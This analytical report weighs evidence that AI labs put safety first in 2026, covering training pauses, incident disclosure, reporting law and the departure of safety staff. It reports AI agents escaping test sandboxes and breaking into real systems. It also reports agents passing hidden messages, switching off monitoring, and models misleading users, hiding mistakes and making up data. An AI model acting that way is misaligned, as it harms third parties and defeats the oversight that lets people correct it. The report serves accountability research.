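On 20 September, OpenAI found that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The pause lasted at most 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a misprint, since OpenAI announced the pause only late in the month.

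The agent escaped 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run under the August safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had cut many of its training systems' internet connections but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. It later had agents attack those services, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had evidently ended the August pause before it knew how secure its systems were.

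Since the October restart, OpenAI has applied a stricter condition by training its frontier models without live internet access and giving them stored copies of web pages instead. This is a continuing sacrifice, because agents that practise on stored pages may learn less about using real websites. The restriction also guards against weaknesses that nobody has found yet, which a patch for a single known weakness would not do. The conditions a lab sets for restarting can be better evidence of its intentions than the length of the pause.

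While training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026), the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and persist through obstacles. In tests, it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

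The cancellation cost OpenAI only the additional sales that an improved version would have brought, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Origo notes that the company can use the underlying model for further training. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers who had expected an update in October waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on the planned release date. To learn whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, an observer would need both versions' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

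OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Businesses that delegate work to an agent need to know what it did, so a model that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI was under scrutiny after two escapes, and another accident could have damaged its plans to raise money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Altman had already signalled that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting. Putting off the sale of shares may have made a delayed product easier to accept, because OpenAI no longer had to impress new shareholders that autumn.

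The earlier example of a cancelled product used a ratio of 10, or 3 if a complacent lab would cancel more readily. A ratio of about 2 is more realistic for GPT-6.1, given the commercial reasons and the quick successor. The ratio is still above 1 because the model was apparently capable enough to sell, and a complacent lab could have released it with a warning.

### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's other delays attracted less attention. The public learned only on 31 August that Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April. After finding in July that its models had entered real computer systems, the company suspended higher-risk training exercises for several weeks and certain cybersecurity tests until around the end of August.

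The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express. A month is about 60 per cent of the usual time at the top. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledges that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and hurt its competitive position.

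A prospectus is a more reliable source than a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements. But that risk also leads companies to disclose anything that might go wrong, so the admission of competitive harm is partly routine. Anthropic also had a strong commercial motive to prevent theft. The delay and the transfer of 150 engineers to security and related work may have come from the same concern, in which case they are not independent evidence.

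Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, which gave him a reason to emphasise Meta's own caution. Meta has not been first on Epoch AI's list at any time since GPT-4, so even a sincere delay can't show what it would do with a lead.

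### Reaction or reinvestment

Critics can fairly object that most of these decisions were reactions to something that had already gone wrong.

| Decision | What came before it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted | Concern about its hacking ability | General release of such models in June |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | The Hugging Face attack and early results on Astra | Over by 18 August; Astra released on 3 September |
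| OpenAI's largest run held back | The same | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's escape | Restarted offline on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | Failed safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic's tests and exercises suspended | Unauthorised access to real systems | Resumed after several weeks |
| Anthropic's training run delayed | Concern about theft | Began more than a month late |

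Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, calls OpenAI's August pause the act of "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". No company wants to train models that break out of their containers, sabotage their own usefulness and expose the company to lawsuits. On this view, even a lab that didn't care about the public would have paused, so the pause isn't reinvestment.

Some complacent labs would probably continue after a serious attack by their own models, but many would pause, so a pause is weaker evidence of reinvestment than the lack of one is of complacency. Suppose a reinvesting lab pauses after such an attack with probability 0.95 and a complacent one with probability 0.7. A pause is then about 1.4 times as likely from the reinvesting lab. An observer who was 50 per cent confident that a lab was reinvesting would become 58 per cent confident after seeing a pause, and 14 per cent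 confident after seeing none.

The reply is stronger where a lab had discretion. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for a model with critical hacking abilities, but OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had those abilities. It acted on 7 August, when it could not yet rule them out, and confirmed them only on 1 September. A complacent lab could have carried on as usual for the three and a half weeks until they were confirmed. OpenAI also held back the largest run while it gathered evidence of good behaviour, which went further than repairing the fault that had let the agents out.

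thezvi accepts much of Saxe's argument but still gives OpenAI some credit, because a company has to start by acting carefully when this is cheap or in its own interest. He also points out that OpenAI needed the pause because it had neglected alignment, oversight and infrastructure for so long. A pause can thus be evidence of earlier complacency and of later improvement at the same time, as with the invented lab Birch, which spent heavily only after an accident. For OpenAI's August measures as a whole, a ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable. The September escape then showed that they were inadequate, though a careful lab could also have missed those weaknesses.

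Better evidence would come from a leading lab that stopped training before any accident, without a rule requiring it, and moved the freed chips to safety work. The Mythos restriction comes closest, since Anthropic acted on what the model could do rather than on harm it was known to have done. But Anthropic restricted sales without stopping training, so its capability research could continue.

### Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads

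Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before February 2026, it committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

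Anthropic replaced this on 24 February with promises that depend on what its competitors do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Anthropic's policy includes a clause headed "Anthropic in the lead", which applies when the company has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy sets different terms for other situations.

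| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until it has contained the risk or lost its significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
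| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

The words in the last row come from a sentence that Anthropic added in April and kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic presented the addition as a clarification after readers questioned the wording. The new sentence leaves the company free to pause, but an observer could never show that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing.

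The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. Under the July version, Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic says the threshold is not met if other factors cancel out the speedup from automation. The restriction of Mythos concerned hacking and the delayed training run concerned theft, so neither shows whether Anthropic would keep this promise.

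For a leader past that bar, the clause implies a limit on how long it has to wait. If rivals keep advancing while Anthropic stands still,

longest promised delay = lead at the start − smallest lead that counts as significant

The policy does not specify how long a lead must be to count as significant. If the threshold were eight weeks, Anthropic would have to wait up to 18 weeks with a 26-week lead and not at all with a seven-week lead. Most leads are short, so the clause will rarely require a long delay. It would require none if two labs were nearly level, even if both had adopted it and thought their models dangerous.

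Within that limit, the clause requires almost exactly what reinvestment means, which is making a sacrifice when no rival is forcing the pace. It also resembles the "pacing" pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm waits until either safety or its rival catches up. The old promise required more, but a lab might well have abandoned it when a careless rival caught up. Anthropic can also revise the new promise with its board's approval, and it issued four further versions of the policy between February and July.

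Adopting the clause is almost no evidence of reinvestment, because a complacent lab could accept it without giving up much. Anthropic's conduct at the time is better evidence. Amodei says the company first had Mythos-class models in February, the same month it weakened its promise to pause. It then kept those models from the general public until June, although the new clause did not require this.

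If Anthropic ever invokes the clause, how the delay ends will matter most. If it ends because the safety work is finished, Anthropic should give outsiders a strong argument to examine. If it ends because a rival has caught up, it could end just when the danger is greatest, with two labs racing to release highly capable models. A complacent leader could also overestimate its rivals as an excuse not to wait. The test depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, so someone with access to its internal forecasts, such as METR's embedded team, would have to check whether the company had really stopped believing it was ahead.

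## Incident detection, disclosure and repair

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. Even a careful lab can have such an incident. Its response is often better evidence than the incident, because noticing a break-in, warning the victim and removing the cause all depend on monitoring and habits the lab already had. The victim may also have its own record of the dates, which would make a slow response hard to hide.

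### Four intervals

An assessor can divide the response into four intervals.

| Interval | Ends when | What a long interval suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | Thin monitoring |
| Detection to containment | The activity stops and the agents lose their access | Staff who can't, or won't, stop a test |
| Detection to disclosure | The lab tells the victim, the authorities or the public | A slow investigation, or reluctance to admit fault |
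| Disclosure to verified repair | Someone outside the lab confirms that the fix works | A superficial fix, or nobody checking |

The disclosure lag, meaning the time between an incident and the lab telling anyone, combines two of these:

disclosure lag = occurrence to detection + detection to disclosure

A long disclosure lag, the time between a break-in and telling the victim, can mean that a lab has poor monitoring or that it is hiding something. A lab with poor monitoring might take 60 days to discover a break-in and tell the victim a day later. A lab that discovers a break-in after a day but hides it for 60 has the same 61-day lag.

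An assessor should also record who first noticed the incident. If it was the victim, the lab's monitoring failed, and the lab deserves little credit for then admitting what the victim was about to find out.

### Five cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, according to its technical report on the attack. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

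In an earlier break-in that came to light later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agent obtained non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it saw patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks after the email.

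Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, although they did. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and published its findings on 30 July.

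Less is known about Google and Meta. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian news report, mentions that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during tests in May. Google confirmed this around 19 September, after press reports. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

| Case | First to detect it | Occurrence to detection | Detection to containment | Detection to disclosure | Disclosure to verified repair |
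|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim | About 2 days (victim); 8 days (OpenAI) | Unknown (victim); under 6 hours to begin stopping the tests (OpenAI) | OpenAI told the victim after 1 day and the public after 2 | Still open in November |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | At most 54 days | Unknown | At least 29 days to the victim and 43 to the public | Unknown |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Same day | 4 days to the victims it could reach, 7 to the public | Unknown |
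| Google's tests, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public about four months after the event | Unknown |
| Meta's tests, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public on 5 August | Unknown |

The labs that published the most look worst in the table. Readers can't tell whether Google responded slowly, because they don't know when it detected the break-ins. An assessor should therefore ask Google and Meta for the missing dates before ranking the four labs, and should count a refusal against either lab.

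### When detection begins

OpenAI's eight days look reasonable only if it first detected the problem on 19 July. Its own report describes several earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated as the report's main news.

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a server failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

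If detection began on 26 May, OpenAI knew about the underlying behaviour 46 days before the break-in and took 55 days to contain it. The company accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. The staff who saw the messages in May had evidently not made the danger clear to those leaders.

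An assessor should ask for two dates: when the first alert came, and when someone with the power to stop the test understood it. The time between them shows how quickly the lab escalates warnings. A lab that reports only the later date can appear to have contained the incident quickly even if it escalated the alert slowly.

Careful people can misread behaviour they have never seen before, so one missed warning would be weak evidence of complacency. Missing three in six weeks seems about twice as likely at a complacent lab as at a reinvesting one, which would lower an observer's confidence in reinvestment from 50 to 33 per cent. Treating the three misses as independent would exaggerate the evidence, because one mistaken belief, that the test environment would hold, probably explains them all.

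### The four weeks before OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, which is evidence about its monitoring. It then went at least 29 more days without telling Services Australia, which is better evidence about its priorities.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning Services Australia. This is a weak defence, because the agent had got in without an account or password, and Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness still existed. For four weeks, anyone else who found it could have used it too. A short warning on 12 August would have let the agency start repairs while OpenAI continued its investigation.

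OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government was responsible for some of that delay, but OpenAI could have telephoned. Kwon conceded that the response was "not good enough".

There is a point in OpenAI's favour. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if the company had not sent the email. Suppose a reinvesting lab would tell an unsuspecting victim with probability 0.9 and a complacent one with probability 0.5. Among labs that do tell, suppose that 20 per cent of reinvesting ones and 50 per cent of complacent ones would wait four weeks or more. The likelihood ratio for a late warning is

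(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.72

The email was to OpenAI's credit, but the delay slightly outweighed it, so an observer's confidence that OpenAI was reinvesting its lead in safety would fall from 50 to 42 per cent.

OpenAI warned Hugging Face much faster, within a day of its own alert, but had little to gain by staying silent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The FBI was also involved, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Almost any lab would have owned up, so the ratio is close to 1. It is also close to 1 for Google's confirmation of a story already in the press.

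Anthropic deserves more credit for its disclosure. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, and it contacted them four days after starting its review. The disclosure seems to favour reinvestment by a ratio of about 2 to 1. The ratio would be higher, but OpenAI had confessed first, which made Anthropic's admission less damaging.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would warn victims even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the previous week the company had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It isn't clear from KBC's account whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery, but even if they ran from the discovery, two days is a large improvement on 29.

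### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's voluntary code of practice all set deadlines for reporting incidents to governments. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The last column of the table shows when a report on the Medicare breach would have been due if each rule had covered it, counting from 12 August.

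| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Due date for Medicare, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New York State | 15 August |
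| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 17 August |

The European deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

SB 53 probably did not cover the Medicare breach. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

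- access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

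Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach, and the controls the agent bypassed belonged to the Australian government. New York's definition largely follows California's, so the RAISE Act would probably not have covered the breach either, even if it had been in force. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits best, but OpenAI could argue that a leak of health statistics isn't serious, or that the code doesn't apply to a model it used only in-house.

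If all three rules had applied, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have come 14 days after California's deadline, 26 days after New York's and 24 days after the European one. But none of the rules requires the lab to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have filed all three reports on time without telling Services Australia about the hole in its portal. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

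All three deadlines also start running only once the lab knows about an incident, so a lab that doesn't look for incidents can't miss a deadline, no matter how long break-ins go unnoticed.

### The reporting paradox

A lab that improves its monitoring will usually have more incidents to report, and may therefore look more dangerous just as it becomes safer. The number that the public hears about depends on four things:

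incidents disclosed = incidents that occur × share of activity monitored × share of those caught × share disclosed

Suppose a lab has 100 incidents in a year, monitors 20 per cent of its agents' activity, catches half of the incidents there and discloses everything it catches. It reports 10. The next year, it has 60 incidents and monitors 90 per cent of the activity. If it still catches half of the incidents there and discloses them all, it reports 27. Reported incidents have almost tripled, although actual incidents have fallen by 40 per cent.

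A reader who knew the share of activity monitored could answer the question in this example by working back from 10 to 100 and from 27 to 60. The calculation assumes that unmonitored activity is no riskier than the rest, which was probably untrue at OpenAI. Before July, the company monitored models' reasoning mainly where staff used agents to write code, and less in research, where models ran without the usual safeguards. A lab in that position could monitor 95 per cent of its activity and still miss most of the danger, so it should publish the share separately for each kind of work.

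Ranking labs by their published incident totals for 2026 would be misleading, because OpenAI and Anthropic searched very different numbers of runs. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. By early October, it had warned more than 100 organisations. It was searching billions of test and training runs, going back to November 2025 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. Anthropic had reported three incidents in its July statement, from 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests.

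Dividing incidents by runs doesn't make the two labs comparable. Six of Anthropic's runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's 80 incidents among billions of runs would give a far lower rate, but most of those runs presumably never asked a model to attack anything. OpenAI also counted incidents rather than runs, and hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack alone. A fair comparison would need both labs to count the same thing in the same kind of test.

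Of the four victims whose reactions are on record (Hugging Face, Services Australia and the two that Anthropic reached), only Hugging Face noticed the break-in without help. The true proportion of victims who notice may be even lower, because the sample excludes incidents that neither the lab nor the victim noticed. A lab that waits for victims to complain will therefore miss most of its incidents.

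The number of incidents that victims discover first can still help show whether incidents are becoming more common, as long as victims don't become much better or worse at noticing them. Suppose a lab's yearly count of incidents rises from 10 to 30. If the number that victims discovered first stays at two, the lab is probably detecting more of what was already happening. If that number rises from two to six, incidents have probably become more common. With numbers this small, an assessor would want data from several years or several labs.

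### What happens to labs that report

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a number that came from OpenAI. The company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

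The lawsuit could lead other labs to conclude that it is safer not to search their records. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't mean the state should leave a lab alone once it has reported. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. If reporting brought immunity from such claims, a careless lab could protect itself by filing a few honest reports. Regulators could instead penalize late or missing reports most heavily, so that a lab that promptly reported 80 incidents would be better off than one that tried to hide five.

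Voluntary reports avoid some of this pressure because the lab chooses what to include. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports covering the previous six months. According to Constantin's *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026), the reports describe models that hid mistakes and made up data. Researchers can learn from the examples but can't estimate how often a problem occurs from six cases that the lab selected.

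### Whether the repairs held

OpenAI's first repair failed within two days. Staff removed the weaknesses they knew about and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Some of these agents came from a model that had been in training while the old server was open and was practised at getting around the software. Staff kept using that model after the repair, and its agents found a new way to pass messages.

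The plan OpenAI published in August goes much further. The company aims to monitor more of its models' tool use and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule is a real concession because it will also stop some harmless experiments.

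OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after studying this attack, so catching the same attack is an easy test.

Outsiders have checked only parts of the repair. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the company's response from 19 July. In a separate study of OpenAI's monitoring, the two groups found new flaws but had not verified the fixes. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings about the attack, but validating those findings does not show whether the repairs work.

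| Repair | Outside check | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rebuilt server, 6 July | None known | Agents reached the internet again by 8 July |
| OpenAI's cuts to its research systems' internet access, from July | None known | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | METR and Redwood found flaws | OpenAI reported in October that agents could disable monitoring |
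| Anthropic's changes to its tests and monitoring | METR review planned in August | Unknown |

The September escape counts directly against the repair, because OpenAI had cut those connections to prevent such an escape. The October finding is more ambiguous. In the complaint, Bonta notes that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for discovering and reporting this itself, but the monitoring was the main safeguard in its August plan.

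In September, OpenAI also made a statement on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can be more useful than a list of repairs because the lab has to say what each safeguard is for and what would show that it had failed. But a complacent lab can also write a persuasive argument, so the statement should count for little until an outsider has tried to refute an actual safety case, first by challenging the assumption that monitoring will stay switched on.

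A long enough period without incidents could show that the repairs work, but only if the monitoring is good. If similar incidents happened once a month on average and the repair did nothing, the chance of three months passing without one would be about 5 per cent. If the lab noticed only half of them, the chance of three months without a known incident would rise to 22 per cent, and if it noticed none, to 100 per cent.

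Anthropic had a simpler fault to fix. Its test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. An outsider could check the repair by trying to reach the internet from inside a test. In July, the company also promised closer monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on its partners. On 31 August, it described the changes it had made since then, but it was still planning an independent review by METR. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry in October that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no break-ins at Australian government websites. That is reassuring about those websites, but it doesn't show whether the repairs work.

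Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is fair for most of what happened, since the company had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was not. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it realised that its target was real, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

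Closing the internet connection would not change how a model behaves the next time someone leaves one open. METR could test that behavior by setting up a decoy computer outside an exercise, giving the model clear signs that the computer belongs to a real company, and counting how often the model stops.

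## Departures and dismissals of safety staff

Safety staff may eventually leave if their warnings lead to no action, as happened with some warnings at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. They know more than any outsider about how a lab treats their work, so observers pay close attention when they resign. But people also change jobs for reasons unrelated to safety, and newspapers never report most resignations.

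### The exit rate of safety staff

The basic measure of retention is the yearly exit rate:

exit rate = people who left during the year ÷ average number employed during the year

An assessor should compare the rate at which a lab's safety staff leave or are dismissed with the rates for its other staff and for safety staff at other labs.

A lab with 120 safety staff, about as many as Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, would lose an average of 18 a year if its annual attrition rate were 15 per cent. The standard deviation is about 4 people (√(120 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 3.9), so losing 14 one year and 22 the next would be unremarkable. The team would have to lose about 26 people, or 22 per cent, in a year before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the seven weeks that a typical lead lasts, it would lose two or three, which is too few for retention to show what a lab did with one short lead.

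A handful of public resignations says little about the exit rate, because their number also depends on two other things:

publicised exits = team size × exit rate × share of leavers who speak out

A team of 40 with 15 per cent annual turnover loses six people a year. If one leaver in six speaks out, the team has one public resignation a year, and three if it grows to 120 people. A newspaper could report that public resignations had tripled, although each employee was as likely to leave as before.

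Comparing departure rates across teams and labs helps to rule out causes unrelated to safety. Suppose a lab loses 25 per cent of its safety staff and 20 per cent of its other staff in a year, while rival labs lose 14 and 12 per cent. The gap between safety staff and other staff is 5 points at this lab and 2 points at its rivals, so only 3 points are specific to this lab's safety staff. In a safety team of 120, that is between three and four people, which is less than the variation that chance produces in a single year. An assessor would need several years of figures to be confident that the extra 3-point gap was real.

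Published estimates of retention do not separate safety staff from other employees. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Those figures correspond to yearly exit rates of roughly 11, 12 and 18 per cent. All three labs have changed a great deal since the estimates were made.

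A count of departures also leaves out people who stay at the company but stop working on safety. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes how OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, lost two leaders this way in less than a year. OpenAI reassigned the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, reportedly to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said he would probably still contribute to preparedness in some way.

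### Public resignations and their stated reasons

One of the few public figures on how many safety staff have left a lab comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of about 30 people there who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), only about 16 remained by August. He described a steady series of departures, with "people sort of individually giving up".

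Chance is a poor explanation for that loss. If each of the 30 had a 15 per cent probability of leaving within a year, the probability of losing 14 or more would be about one in 26,000. Even with a 30 per cent exit rate, it would be only 4 per cent. These calculations assume that people decide independently, but researchers often leave because a manager or friend has left. OpenAI had also lost both heads of its Superalignment team and closed the team in May. Shared causes like these make a large loss less surprising, but it is still not reassuring.

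The figure came from a critic who had already left, and OpenAI's reply, as Goldman reports it, defended the company's approach to risk without offering another count. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* similarly found that only three of the ten contributors to the Superalignment team's December 2023 announcement of research grants, excluding administrative and communications staff, were still at OpenAI the following May.

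The best-known resignations of 2026 came with public explanations but no such count.

| Person | Left | Work | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance research | He no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led Superalignment | Safety had come second to products |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, early 2026 | Research | OpenAI was designing models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare |
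| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safeguards research | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Early-stage model training | Labs were racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, announced October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | OpenAI's culture was not careful enough |

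Some of these reasons fit competitive pressure better than complacency. Olson's column, as reprinted in Mint, quotes Sharma's farewell note about how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". In that passage, Sharma doesn't identify a decision that Anthropic got wrong. Hitzig's complaint is closer to complacency, since she accused OpenAI of repeating Facebook's mistake of putting engagement first. But her complaint is more about the product harming users than about the dangers of increasingly capable models.

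Coxon attracted far more attention than the others. His announcement had over 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, on the stage of training that gives a model its basic knowledge, so he would not count as safety staff. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would in future, because a lab under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

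Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He also still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right about either lab. According to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish news outlet RMF24, he had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety. His resignation is evidence that he found this reputation insufficient, but it is very weak evidence that Anthropic was complacent, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

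A reply from someone who stayed may be more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger knows far more than Coxon about Anthropic's safety research. However, a lab can lack a plan because it hasn't tried to make one or because nobody knows how, and only the first would be complacency.

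### Other reasons for leaving

Safety staff are skilled AI researchers, so rivals and investors also want to hire them. A departure can have several ordinary explanations, some of which would show up in exit rates.

| Reason | Example | Pattern an assessor might find |
|---|---|---|
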